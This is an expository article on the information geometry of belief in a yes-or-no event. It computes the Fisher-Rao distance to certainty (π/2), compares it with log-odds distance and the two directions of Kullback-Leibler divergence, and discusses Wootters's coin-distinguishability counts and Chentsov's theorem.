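# The information geometry of belief in a binary event: the Fisher metric, Kullback-Leibler divergence and the distance to certainty

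## Belief in a yes-or-no event as a point on a line

Information geometry is the study of families of probability distributions as geometric spaces. The mathematics wiki nLab, in its entry *information geometry*, describes the field as differential geometry applied to statistics and credits its systematic theory to N. N. Chentsov and Shun-ichi Amari. Each point is one probability distribution, and the geometry defines how far apart two distributions are. The simplest case is a single event that either happens or does not. A belief about it is one number, the probability p, so the possible beliefs form a line. Even on this line there are several ways to measure distance, and they give different answers about how far an uncertain belief is from p = 1.

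A person who gives a proposition probability 0.999 seems almost certain of it. Suppose a new observation raises the probability to 0.9999. The odds have then risen from 999:1 to 9,999:1, a factor of about ten. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the proposition is true than if it is false. This observation therefore had a likelihood ratio of about ten, and it would have taken an undecided person from odds of 1:1 to about 10:1, or from probability 0.5 to about 0.91. So a move of 0.0009 near the end of the scale takes as much evidence as a move of 0.41 from the middle. Another observation of equal strength would raise the probability from 0.9999 to about 0.99999, and no finite number of them would bring it to 1. Whether certainty is infinitely far away depends on how distance is defined.

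### Credence and chance

The number p can describe either a credence, which is an agent's degree of confidence in a proposition, or a chance, which is the long-run or physical probability of an outcome, such as a coin's bias towards heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes degrees of confidence from physical probabilities, which belong to systems in the world whatever anyone thinks about them.

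The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), illustrates the difference between credence and chance with a coin due to be tossed at noon. If you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence in heads should be 50%. It should stay at 50% even if you learn that the coin fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, as long as you remain sure of the chance. If a fairly reliable witness tells you in the afternoon that the coin fell heads, your credence should then be close to 100%, although you are still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%. If you are instead unsure of the bias, you might give credence 27% to a chance of 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%. Your credence in heads should then be the weighted average, 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62, which differs from all three chances.

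Lewis calls the rule behind these answers the Principal Principle. Roughly, your credence in an outcome, supposing its chance is x, should be x, unless you have evidence that bears on the outcome other than through its chance, as in the witness example.

The distinction between credence and chance matters at the ends of the line, where the probability is exactly 0 or 1. Lewis imagines a walker in a labyrinth whose chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at 11:00, 26% at 11:30 and 78% at 11:45. The walker arrives at 11:49, and the chance is 100% from then on. On this account chances of exactly 1 are common, but it does not follow that anyone's credence is or ought to be exactly 1, even about whether the walker arrived. "Certainty" here means a credence of exactly 1 that a proposition is true, or exactly 0 if the certainty is that it is false. The formulas below apply to both credences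 and chances, but movement along the line represents an agent learning something in the case of credence and a change in the world in the case of chance.

### The Bernoulli manifold and its labels

A Bernoulli distribution gives probability p to one outcome and 1 − p to the other. Nielsen and Sun (2017), in *Clustering in Hilbert simplex geometry*, take the Bernoulli manifold to be the set of these distributions with p strictly between 0 and 1. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space close to any point. In one dimension, this means the space extends in both directions from every point, like a line. It would extend in only one direction from 0 or 1, which is one reason for leaving them out.

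The numbers 0 and 1 are valid probabilities, even though this space leaves out these two endpoints. Kolmogorov's standard axioms allow probabilities from 0 to 1 inclusive and require the set of all possibilities to have probability exactly 1. We can still ask how far a point in the space is from either missing endpoint.

Each point can be labeled by its probability p, its odds o = p/(1−p), or its log-odds θ = ln(p/(1−p)). Any one of these determines the other two, since p = o/(1+o) = e^θ/(1+e^θ).

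| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1:1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3:1 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 9:1 | 2.20 |
| 0.909 | 10:1 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 99:1 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 999:1 | 6.91 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999:1 | 9.21 |

As p goes from 0 to 1, the odds go from 0 to infinity and the log-odds go from minus infinity to plus infinity. The log-odds of p and 1 − p differ only in sign, so probabilities below one half mirror those above it.

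Two beliefs can look close together when labelled by probability and far apart when labelled by log-odds. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, compares the step from one in a hundred to one in a million with the step from 11% to 10%. The two steps are almost equal in probability, at 0.009999 and 0.01, but in log-odds the first is 9.2 and the second is 0.11. Yudkowsky holds that intuitions about strength of belief are better based on log-odds, and there is a good case for using them to track evidence. But a label's convenience does not make it a measure of distance, so certainty need not be infinitely far away just because its log-odds are infinite.

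### Why a coordinate is not a distance

A coordinate is a rule for naming points. It must give different points different names and nearby points nearby names, but the choice is otherwise free. *The Basics of Information Geometry* (Caticha, 2014) opens with Einstein's recollection that general relativity took seven more years after its basic ideas were in place because it was hard to give up the idea that "coordinates must have an immediate metrical meaning".

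The positive numbers illustrate the problem. On an ordinary ruler, 0 lies one unit from 1. If we relabel each positive number x with its logarithm, u = ln x, the points 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 become 0, −2.3, −4.6 and −6.9, and the label goes to minus infinity as x approaches 0. Only the labels have changed, so the point x = 0 is still one unit from x = 1.

Probability distributions are just as easy to misread. Cerquides (2021), in *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, imagines an analyst who spreads credence over the possible biases θ of a coin, with density 1/(π√(θ(1−θ))). Plotted against θ, the density has peaks at both ends, as if the analyst suspected a heavily biased coin. Plotted against arcsin θ, it has one peak, at θ = 0, and against 1/θ it has one peak, at θ = 1. The analyst's opinion is the same in all three plots. Cerquides therefore measures the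 density per unit of length under the Fisher metric, which assigns a length to each small change in θ. Measured this way, the density is constant.

### Metrics and the length of a path

A metric supplies what a coordinate lacks. It assigns a length to every small step, and the length may depend on where the step starts. On a line, one positive function g is enough: a small step dp starting at p has squared length g(p) dp², and so length √g(p) dp. The length of a longer stretch is the sum of its small steps, which is an integral:

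length from a to b = ∫ √g(p) dp, taken from p = a to p = b.

In a space of several dimensions, many routes join two points. Nielsen (2018), in *An elementary introduction to information geometry*, defines the distance between them as the length of the shortest route. On a line, the shortest route from a to b is the segment between them, so the distance is the integral from a to b.

Changing the label doesn't change this length, provided the metric is rewritten to match. For the positive numbers, if x = e^u, a step du in the new label has length e^u du. The distance from 1 down to 0 is then the integral of e^u from u = −∞ to u = 0, which is still 1. The new label covers an infinite range, but the length of each step du shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite. The same thing happens on the Bernoulli manifold. If the length of a step is the change in probability, then a step dθ in log-odds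 has length p(1−p) dθ, and integrating from θ = 0 to θ = ∞ gives 1/2, the difference between 0.5 and 1.

A metric puts certainty at infinity only if the length of a step dp grows fast enough as p approaches 1. Suppose this length is dp/(1−p)^k for some fixed number k. The table gives the distance from p = 1/2 to p = 1 − ε for small ε.

| k | Length from 1/2 to 1 − ε | As ε shrinks to 0 |
|---|---|---|
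| 0 | 1/2 − ε | approaches 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2(√(1/2) − √ε) | approaches 1.41 |
| 1 | ln(1/(2ε)) | grows without limit |

In the middle row, where k = 1/2, the distance to certainty is finite even though steps lengthen without bound as p approaches 1. At p = 0.9999, a small step is a hundred times as long as the change in probability it makes. The distance is finite for every k below 1 and becomes infinite at k = 1.

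Near p = 1, the Fisher metric behaves like the case k = 1/2, and log-odds distance behaves like the case k = 1. *Fisher Width* (2026) describes the Bernoulli family as singular at its boundary, because the statistical size of a fixed small interval of probabilities diverges as the interval's base point approaches 0 or 1. This divergence is another reason to leave the endpoints out of the manifold, but they are still a finite Fisher distance from every interior point.

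### Completeness

A space is complete when it has no missing points at a finite distance. More precisely, if the distances among the later members of a sequence shrink towards zero, the sequence must have a limit inside the space. The Bernoulli manifold is incomplete when distance is the plain difference in probability, because the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on meets this condition but its limit, 1, is not in the manifold. In log-odds, each member of the same sequence lies about 2.3 beyond the one before, so the distances do not shrink towards zero.

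For spaces with a smooth metric, an equivalent test of completeness uses paths. Karakhanyan (2017), in *Singular Yamabe problem for scalar flat metrics on the sphere*, proves it as a version of the Hopf–Rinow theorem, a standard result of Riemannian geometry. A path diverges if it eventually leaves every closed and bounded region of the space, where "bounded" also means bounded away from any missing edge. A space that has diverging paths is complete exactly when all of them have infinite length. On the Bernoulli manifold, the closed and bounded regions are those that fit between some ε > 0 and 1 − ε, so a diverging path must run towards 0 or 1. The manifold is therefore complete exactly when no path of finite length reaches either endpoint.

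The set of beliefs is the same in all of these cases. Completeness is a property of the metric, so the set of beliefs alone does not determine whether certainty is at a finite distance.

### Divergences

A divergence also compares two distributions, but without reference to any path between them. Nielsen's definition sets three conditions. The value is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. A small change from that point produces no first-order change in the value. The second-order change is positive, so the value grows like the square of a small difference. The definition does not require the value from q to p to equal the value from p to q, or a detour to be at least as long as the direct route.

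The squared difference in probability, (p − q)², is a simple example of a divergence. Between 0.5 and 0.9 it is 0.16. If the path is split at 0.7, each half contributes 0.04, for a total of 0.08. With a hundred equal steps the total is 0.0016, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows, so adding up a divergence along a path does not give a length. Adding up the square roots of the divergence does give a length. For a hundred steps, each square root is 0.004 and the sum is 0.4, which is the ordinary distance between 0.5 and 0.9.

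Divergences and metrics are connected this way in general. Caticha shows that the relative entropy, better known as Kullback-Leibler divergence, between neighbouring distributions equals half the squared length of the step between them under the Fisher metric. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) derives the Fisher distance, up to a constant factor, by taking the square root of relative entropy as the length of a tiny step and adding up the steps.

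A divergence and the metric derived from it agree only for tiny steps. Between distant points they are separate quantities, and one can be infinite where the other is finite.

### How far certainty is from one half

The distance from an uncertain belief to certainty depends on the measure. Nielsen and Sun compare four measures, which for a yes-or-no event give very different values between p = 1/2 and p = 1. The plain difference in probability is 1/2. The Fisher-Rao distance, which is distance under the Fisher metric, is π/2, or about 1.57. Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if its formula averages over the uncertain belief, and finite if it averages over the certain one. The Hilbert distance, which for two outcomes reduces to the absolute difference in log-odds, is infinite.

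All four treat a belief as a single point p. Lewis's believer divided credence among three possible biases of a coin, and 0.62 doesn't fully describe that state, because another person could arrive at 0.62 from quite different opinions about the bias. Beliefs about an unknown chance form larger spaces, each with its own Fisher metric, and the distance to certainty about the chance depends on which space one uses. With three possible biases, the distance is finite. By the formula that Nielsen and Sun give for any finite number of alternatives, Lewis's believer is 2 arccos(√0.51), or about 1.55, from being certain that the chance is 80%, and no two such beliefs are more than π apart. The distance is infinite for the Beta distributions, a standard two-parameter family of smooth curves that spread credence over every bias between 0 and 1, if every point on the path must also be a Beta distribution.

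## The Fisher metric puts certainty at a finite distance

The Fisher distance between an even chance and certainty is π/2. The information one coin toss gives about the coin's bias p determines the length of a small step at p, and integrating these lengths from p = 1/2 to p = 1 gives the distance.

### The information in one toss

Suppose a coin lands heads with chance p. After one toss, the likelihood of p is the probability of the result given p, which is p for heads and 1 − p for tails. The score is the rate at which the logarithm of the likelihood changes with p. It is 1/p after heads and −1/(1−p) after tails. A score far from zero means that a slightly different p would have made the result much more or less probable.

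The score averages to zero, because p × 1/p − (1−p) × 1/(1−p) = 1 − 1 = 0. Its variance is therefore the average of its square:

p × 1/p² + (1−p) × 1/(1−p)² = 1/p + 1/(1−p) = 1/(p(1−p)).

This variance is the Fisher information of one toss, named after the statistician R. A. Fisher. It equals 4 for a fair coin, about 11 at p = 0.9, 101 at p = 0.99 and 1,001 at p = 0.999. It rises because the rare outcome has a score of increasingly large magnitude. A coin with p = 0.999 seldom lands tails, but when it does the score is −1,000, since a coin with p = 0.998 would have been twice as likely to land tails.

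Fisher information adds across independent tosses, so n tosses carry n/(p(1−p)), as Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023) derive directly in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*. The reciprocal, p(1−p)/n, is the variance of the fraction of heads, which is the obvious estimate of p. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, which *The Fisher metric as a metric on the cotangent bundle* (2023) proves in geometric form, no estimate that is right on average can have a smaller variance, so Fisher information measures the best precision that the tosses allow.

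The Fisher metric uses this information as the coefficient g that turns a small change in probability into a squared length:

ds² = dp²/(p(1−p)).

C. R. Rao proposed this way of measuring distance between distributions in 1945, and Harold Jeffreys used Fisher information in 1946 to construct a rule for prior probabilities. Miyamoto and colleagues trace the idea of this distance to Harold Hotelling in 1930.

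### The length of the line

The distance between two chances is the integral of dp/√(p(1−p)) from one to the other. Writing p as sin²φ makes it easy. Then dp = 2 sin φ cos φ dφ and √(p(1−p)) = sin φ cos φ, so each step has length 2 dφ. Since φ = arcsin √p, the Fisher-Rao distance is

d(p, q) = 2 |arcsin √p − arcsin √q|.

The Fisher distance from 0 to p is 2 arcsin √p, which increases from 0 to π as p goes from 0 to 1. At p = 1/2 this distance is π/2, so certainty is π/2 away in either direction.

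| From | To | Change in probability | Fisher-Rao distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.201 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.927 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.443 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.137 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.571 |

The Fisher metric stretches distances near 0 and 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the probability by less than a tenth as much as going from 0.5 to 0.6, but it covers about two-thirds as much distance. Even so, certainty is a finite distance away. When p is close to 1, the remaining distance is about 2√(1−p), so each extra nine in the probability divides it by about √10, or 3.2. The steps from 0.9 to 0.99, from 0.99 to 0.999 and so on shrink by roughly the same factor, and their total is only 0.64.

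A path of finite length can therefore reach 0 or 1, which the Bernoulli manifold excludes, so the manifold is incomplete under the Fisher metric. Adding these endpoints turns the line into a closed segment of length π, which is complete. Miyamoto and colleagues remark that every manifold in their survey is complete, but this one is not, since they also leave out the endpoints. Their distance formula is still correct because a line has only one direct path between two points.

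### A quarter of a circle

The arcsine can be pictured as an angle on a circle. Each chance p corresponds to the point (√p, √(1−p)). The squares of the coordinates add to 1, so the point lies on a circle of radius 1. Because neither coordinate is negative, the chances from 0 to 1 fill a quarter of the circle. A chance of 0 is at (0, 1), a chance of 1 is at (1, 0), and an even chance is halfway between them, at 45 degrees.

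Doubling both coordinates gives a circle of radius 2, on which arc length equals Fisher length. A small step dp changes the first coordinate, 2√p, by dp/√p and the second, 2√(1−p), by −dp/√(1−p). By Pythagoras, the squared arc length is dp²/p + dp²/(1−p) = dp²/(p(1−p)). The circumference is 4π, so a quarter of the circle has length π. Miyamoto and colleagues prove the same result for any number of outcomes, with part of a sphere in place of the arc, and point out that this picture extends the metric to the boundary, where some outcomes have probability zero.

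On the circle, the points for 0 and 1 are like any others. If a point starts at p = 0 and moves along the arc at constant speed, then after a distance s the chance is p = sin²(s/2) = (1 − cos s)/2. This is also the height of a point on the rim of a wheel of diameter 1 that starts at the bottom and turns through an angle s. The point on the rim rises slowly near the top, but it still gets there after half a turn. In the same way, p changes more and more slowly as it approaches 1, but it reaches 1 at the finite distance s = π.

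In *Optimal Information Transfer and Real-Vector-Space Quantum Theory*, the physicist William Wootters (2013) describes an experiment in which the probability follows this arc. Photons pass through a polarising filter tilted at an angle θ from the horizontal, and a detector then registers each one as either horizontal or vertical. The chance of "horizontal" is cos²θ. Turning the filter by one degree covers a Fisher length of about 0.035, whatever the starting angle. At 45 degrees the chance is even, and turning the filter through those 45 degrees to the horizontal raises it to 1.

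Some authors leave out the doubling and use the angle itself as the distance. *Wootters' distance revisited*, by Majtey, Lamberti and colleagues, gives this distance for two outcomes as arccos(√(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q))). On that scale the whole line has length π/2, and certainty lies π/4 from an even chance. The Hellinger distance, another common measure, uses the straight chord between two points instead of the arc. On the circle of radius 2, the chord from an even chance to certainty has length 1.531, against 1.571 for the arc.

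### The coefficient and the distance

The length has to come out the same with log-odds θ as the label. Since dp = p(1−p) dθ, a step dθ has Fisher length

dp/√(p(1−p)) = √(p(1−p)) dθ = e^(θ/2)/(1 + e^θ) dθ.

The integral of this expression is 2 arctan(e^(θ/2)), which goes from 0 at θ = −∞ to π at θ = +∞. At θ = 0 it is π/2, so half the length lies on each side of an even chance, as before. For large θ, the length of a unit of log-odds falls off like e^(−θ/2).

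The metric's coefficient, unlike the length, depends on the label. The table below compares three labels for the stretch from an even chance to certainty. The last label, s, is the distance along the arc from p = 0.

| Label | Coefficient | Behaviour as p approaches 1 | Range of the label | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 1/(p(1−p)) | grows without limit | 0.5 to 1 | π/2 |
| Log-odds θ | p(1−p) | falls to zero | 0 to infinity | π/2 |
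| Arc length s | 1 | stays at 1 | π/2 to π | π/2 |

The Fisher metric's coefficient in terms of p tends to infinity as p approaches 1, but the distance to p = 1 is finite. Confusing the two is a likely source of the claim that the metric puts certainty infinitely far away. *State Preparation in Quantum Optics* notes that the squared length ds² tends to infinity when one of the probabilities is zero, then integrates and obtains an ordinary angle. The coefficient alone can't show how far away certainty is, because labelling the same beliefs by log-odds gives a coefficient that tends to zero there instead. The coefficient in p is large near p = 1 because a tiny difference in p there makes a large proportional difference to how often the coin lands tails.

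### Telling coins apart

Fisher-Rao distance measures how well we can distinguish one chance from another by tossing a coin. If a coin has chance p of landing heads, the fraction of heads in n tosses typically misses p by about √(p(1−p)/n), its standard deviation. With 100 tosses, this error is 0.05 for a fair coin and about 0.01 for a coin with p = 0.99. Dividing the error by √(p(1−p)) gives its Fisher length, which is 1/√n, or 0.1, for both coins. Wootters draws the error as a region of uncertainty around each point. The regions vary in size when the axes are probabilities, but are the same size when the axes are square roots of probabilities.

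In 1981 Wootters turned this observation into a way of defining distance by counting. Two coins count as distinguishable in n tosses if their chances differ by at least the sum of their two standard deviations, a criterion that *SAT problem and Limit of Solomonoff's inductive reasoning theory* (2025) restates. Each standard deviation has a Fisher length of about 1/√n, so distinguishable coins must be about 2/√n apart. The line has length π, and the number of coins that fit along it is roughly

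π ÷ (2/√n) = π√n/2.

For 100 tosses, the number of distinguishable coins is 15.7, or about 16. (On the half scale, the coins are 1/√n apart on a line of length π/2, which gives the same count.) Starting from a fair coin and moving 0.2 at a time towards certainty gives chances of heads of 0.500, 0.599, 0.695, 0.782, 0.859, 0.921, 0.966 and 0.993. The gap between neighbours shrinks from 0.099 to 0.027, but 100 tosses separate each neighbouring pair about equally well. The seven mirror images below one half bring the total to 15, and starting instead from a coin that never lands heads gives 16.

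More tosses make finer distinctions possible, so the count grows without limit, but only roughly in proportion to √n. Doubling it takes about four times as many tosses. Wootters's distance is the limit of the count divided by √n. Between a fair coin and one that always lands heads, that limit is π/4, the Fisher-Rao distance on the half scale.

The same criterion gives the number of tosses needed to separate two particular coins.

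| Chances | Fisher-Rao distance | Tosses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.201 | about 98 |
| 0.5 and 0.509 | 0.018 | about 12,300 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 0.137 | about 212 |
| 0.999 and 1 | 0.063 | about 1,000 |

The second and third pairs both differ by 0.009 in probability, but the pair near the middle takes nearly sixty times as many tosses to tell apart. The last pair shows why certainty is at a finite distance. A coin with a 0.999 chance of heads produces one tail in a thousand tosses on average, and a single tail rules out a coin with chance 1. A finite number of tosses is enough to tell a chance of exactly 1 from any other fixed chance, and only a few are needed to tell it from an even chance.

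This compares two coins whose chances stay fixed. It does not imply that a long run of heads could make an observer certain that a coin always lands heads, since a coin with a chance slightly below 1 could have produced the same run. A credence does not generate tosses, so applying the Fisher-Rao distance to credences means treating each one as if it were the chance of the event and measuring how easily repeated trials would distinguish the two chances. The change in log-odds measures a different quantity, the amount of evidence that would move an agent from one credence to the other.

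The counting argument also relies on approximating the distribution of the fraction of heads by a bell curve, which is reasonable only if heads and tails each turn up more than a few times. In 212 tosses, a coin with a 0.999 chance of heads has about an 81% chance of showing no tails, so the standard deviation describes the spread of its results only crudely. (A coin with a 0.99 chance of heads has about a 12% chance of showing no tails, so the tosses still help distinguish the two coins.) Wootters acknowledges that the equal-sized regions take more and more tosses to appear as the chance of heads approaches 0 or 1. For any chance strictly between 0 and 1, some finite number of tosses is enough.

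Levitin, Toffoli and Walton, in *Information and Distinguishability of Ensembles of Identical Quantum States*, object that Wootters's criterion seems arbitrary, since the threshold could as well be half the sum of the two standard deviations, or twice it. They replace it with a standard from information theory. Suppose a sender encodes a long message in a series of coins, choosing the bias of each one, and a receiver sees n tosses of each coin. They calculate how many different biases the sender can in effect use per coin if the receiver is to decode the message with as small a chance of error as desired. For large n the answer is √(πn/(2e)), or about 7.6 for 100 tosses, roughly half of Wootters's count. Like his count, it grows as √n and is proportional to the length of the arc. Their objection to the number 16 is fair, but the geometry does not depend on the choice of threshold.

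### Chentsov's theorem

Relabelling also leaves lengths unchanged under many other metrics on the line, so the Fisher metric needs a justification beyond the counting of coins. Chentsov found a condition that singles it out, in a theorem that *Chentsov's Theorem* (2021) dates to 1972.

Chentsov required every length to stay the same when outcomes are split at odds that don't depend on p. Suppose that after each toss someone rolls a die if the coin landed heads and records whether it showed a six, or draws a card if the coin landed tails and records whether it was a heart. The record now has four possible entries instead of two, but it holds no more information about p than the toss alone, because the odds of the die and the card are fixed. Merging the entries in pairs recovers the original result. *Hommage to Chentsov's theorem* (Fujiwara, 2022) gives the general form, in which the probabilities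 (p, 1−p) become (λp, (1−λ)p, μ(1−p), (1−μ)(1−p)), where λ and μ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1.

The Fisher metric meets the requirement. Its squared step length is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared change in probability divided by the probability. When heads is split in the ratio λ to 1−λ, the two parts contribute λ dp²/p and (1−λ) dp²/p, which add up to the original contribution, dp²/p. Ordinary straight-line distance does not meet the requirement. Its squared step length is the sum of the squared changes, which is 2dp² for the two original outcomes. Splitting each outcome in half reduces this to 4 × (dp/2)² = dp², so recording whether an irrelevant die lands odd or even along with each toss would reduce the distance between two coins.

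The theorem applies to a family of metrics, one for each number of outcomes n = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each metric must vary continuously from point to point and be Riemannian, meaning that the squared length of a small step is a quadratic expression in the changes in probability, as in Pythagoras's theorem. If every split preserves lengths, then every metric in the family is the Fisher metric multiplied by the same constant. *Construction of Exponential Families from Statistical Manifolds* (2025) notes that later work extended the result to infinite sets of outcomes.

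A proof for the two-outcome line is short enough to give here.

1. Start with N equally likely outcomes. Renaming the outcomes must not change any length, and at this perfectly symmetric point the only quadratic expression with that property is a constant, c(N), times the sum of the squared changes.
2. Split each of the N outcomes into M equal parts. Each change becomes M changes of one M-th the size, so the sum of squares falls by a factor of M. To keep the length the same, c(NM) must equal M × c(N). Starting from M outcomes and splitting each into N parts shows that it also equals N × c(M). Both can hold for all N and M only if c(N) = cN for some fixed c.
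3. Now take a coin with a rational chance, p = k/N. Split heads into k equal parts and tails into N − k equal parts, which gives N equally likely outcomes. A step dp changes each part of heads by dp/k and each part of tails by −dp/(N−k). The squared length is cN × (dp²/k + dp²/(N−k)), which equals c × dp²/(p(1−p)).
4. Continuity extends the formula to irrational chances.

The two scales in use come from different choices of the constant c. Rescaling by a positive constant keeps a finite distance finite, so the distance to certainty is finite under every metric the theorem allows.

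Merging can also destroy information when the combined outcomes carry different evidence about the coin, and so can random errors in a record. *The Fisher metric as a metric on the cotangent bundle* reviews the result that no such process lengthens a step. For example, if a witness misreports one toss in ten, a fair coin still has an even chance of being reported as heads, but a coin that is certain to land heads has only a 0.9 chance. The distance between the two coins shrinks from 1.571 to 0.927 because the reports make them harder to tell apart.

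### What the theorem leaves open on the line

The proof has to use sets of more than two outcomes to reach its conclusion about two, because Chentsov's condition is weak if there are never more than two. Under Fujiwara's definition, each original outcome must keep at least one outcome of its own, so two outcomes can be mapped to two only by leaving them alone or swapping them. The condition then requires only that the coefficient be the same at p and at 1 − p. The coefficients 1, 1/(p(1−p)) and 1/(p(1−p))² all satisfy this, but they give the whole line lengths of 1, π and infinity respectively, so symmetry alone doesn't determine whether certainty is at a finite distance.

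The Fisher metric is unique because we require the metric on the line to be consistent with metrics on all larger sets of outcomes. This is reasonable in statistics, where the number of outcomes often depends on how finely someone chose to keep records, but it is an extra requirement. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) stresses that the original theorem characterises a metric defined on all models with finite data, and notes that some theorems of this type leave open whether an individual model has another natural metric.

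The requirement that the metric be Riemannian also rules out more than it appears to. Nielsen and Sun prove that the Hilbert distance, which for two outcomes is the log-odds distance, never increases when outcomes merge. They report the same of total variation, which for two outcomes is the difference in probability. Splitting outcomes in fixed ratios leaves both distances unchanged. But with three outcomes, the set of points within a small distance of a given point is a hexagon under either distance, whereas a Riemannian metric would make it an ellipse. Chentsov's theorem excludes both distances for that reason. With two outcomes, the probabilities lie on a line, so this difference in shape disappears and both distances come from Riemannian metrics.

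The theorem is a strong argument for using the Fisher metric to compare chances through repeated trials, with any number of outcomes and a quadratic rule for small steps. It is a weaker argument against using log-odds distance to compare credences in a single proposition, because log-odds distance stays the same when two agents with different credences agree on the likelihood ratio of an observation and update by Bayes' rule. The Fisher-Rao distance between them generally changes.

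## Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in one direction and finite in the other

Unlike the Fisher-Rao distance, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence depends on direction. The divergence of certainty from an even chance is ln 2, or about 0.69, but the divergence of an even chance from certainty is infinite.

### The formula in both directions

For a binary event, the KL divergence from p to q is

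D(q||p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

Each logarithm compares the two distributions' probabilities for one outcome, and q supplies the weights for the average. The divergence is measured in nats, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. The divergence is zero if q = p and positive otherwise.

Exchanging p and q changes the result. For chances of 0.9 and 0.99,

D(0.9||0.99) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144,

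D(0.99||0.9) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.1) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071.

The forum post *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* interprets these numbers as evidence. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a toss favours one chance over the other, and D(q||p) is the average evidence per toss in favour of q over p when q is the true chance. With these two coins, a head favours 0.99 by only 0.095 nats, while a tail favours 0.9 by 2.303 nats. The 0.9 coin produces tails ten times as often, so evidence for the true chance accumulates about twice as fast with that coin as with the 0.99 coin.

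### The limits at certainty

If q = 1, the second term of the formula vanishes, because x ln x tends to 0 as x does. This leaves

D(1||p) = −ln p,

which is finite for every p above 0. It is 0.693 for p = 1/2 and 0.105 for p = 0.9.

When the certain distribution is the second argument, D(p||1) contains the term (1−p) ln((1−p)/0), which is infinite for every p below 1, even p = 0.999999. The table shows the divergence in both directions between a probability of 1/2 and a probability p that approaches 1.

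| p | Average over the even chance | Average over p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 1.614 | 0.637 |
| 0.999 | 2.761 | 0.685 |
| 0.9999 | 3.912 | 0.692 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.693 |

The middle column grows without limit, but slowly. Each extra nine adds about 1.15, half of ln 10, because the even chance gives tails a weight of one half. With a hundred nines the divergence is only about 114.

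The order matters when p and q are credences. D(q||p) is the usual measure of the information an agent gains by moving from credence p to credence q, with the average taken under the new credence. An agent who becomes certain by moving from 1/2 to 1 gains ln 2 nats, or one bit. An agent who gives up that certainty and returns to 1/2 gains an infinite amount.

### What the two values mean in coin tosses

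Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the asymmetry with a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. An observer who sees seven heads in a row tends to believe that the coin always lands heads but can't be sure, while an observer who sees two heads and a tail knows that the coin is the fair one.

If a coin always lands heads, each toss multiplies the odds favoring "always heads" over "heads with probability p" by 1/p, so the evidence grows by −ln p per toss. For p = 1/2, seven heads give a likelihood ratio of 2⁷ = 128. An observer who began with even odds would then have credence 0.992 in "always heads". More heads would raise this credence, but no finite number would raise it to 1.

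If the coin has probability p of landing heads, each head still counts slightly in favour of "always heads", until the first tail refutes it. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* calls an event that is possible under only one of two distributions a "smoking gun". A tail is such an event, and it is infinitely strong evidence against "always heads". Each toss has probability 1−p of landing tails, so the average evidence per toss is infinite.

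The infinite divergence therefore corresponds to quick and conclusive proof, but it does not measure how long the proof takes. D(1/2||1) and D(0.999||1) are both infinite, even though the first tail takes an average of two tosses with a fair coin and a thousand with a coin whose probability of heads is 0.999.

*Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* gives a parallel explanation in terms of codes. An efficient code uses short codewords for probable outcomes and long ones for improbable outcomes. KL divergence is the average extra length of a message when the code was designed for the wrong distribution. A code designed for a coin that always lands heads needs no symbols to report that coin's results, but it has no codeword for tails, so it can't report the tosses of a fair coin. Using a fair coin's code for the coin that always lands heads wastes one bit per toss.

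### How many observations separate two small chances

D(q||p) is the average evidence per observation, so its reciprocal is the number of observations needed for each unit of evidence. In *Statistical Inference*, Wolpert shows that the expected number of observations needed to raise the log-odds of a true hypothesis by a given amount is at least that amount divided by the KL divergence, where the divergence is an average under the true distribution.

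Suppose a machine's chance of failing on each run is either 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. An inspector starts with even odds and wants to reach credence 0.99 in the correct value, which means raising its log-odds by ln 99, or about 4.6.

| True chance of failure | KL divergence per run | Runs per nat, 1/D | Runs to reach 0.99, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,800 | 12,700 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,600 | 48,700 |

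If the true chance is 10⁻⁶, nearly all the evidence comes from runs without a failure. Each one multiplies the odds in favour of the safer machine by only about 1.0001, so the inspector needs about 46,400 in a row. The average number of runs needed is slightly higher because an occasional failure lowers the odds.

If the true chance is 10⁻⁴, the evidence comes from failures, each of which multiplies the odds in favour of the riskier machine by 100. A failure occurs about once in 10,000 runs, and the uneventful runs in between lower those odds. One failure is rarely enough to reach credence 0.99, so the inspector usually has to wait for two. This takes about 20,000 runs, well above the lower bound of 12,700.

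Evidence can also mislead, since even the safer machine might fail on its first run. Wolpert shows that this risk is bounded. If an inspector starts with even odds, the probability that their credence in the true hypothesis ever falls to 1% is at most 1/99.

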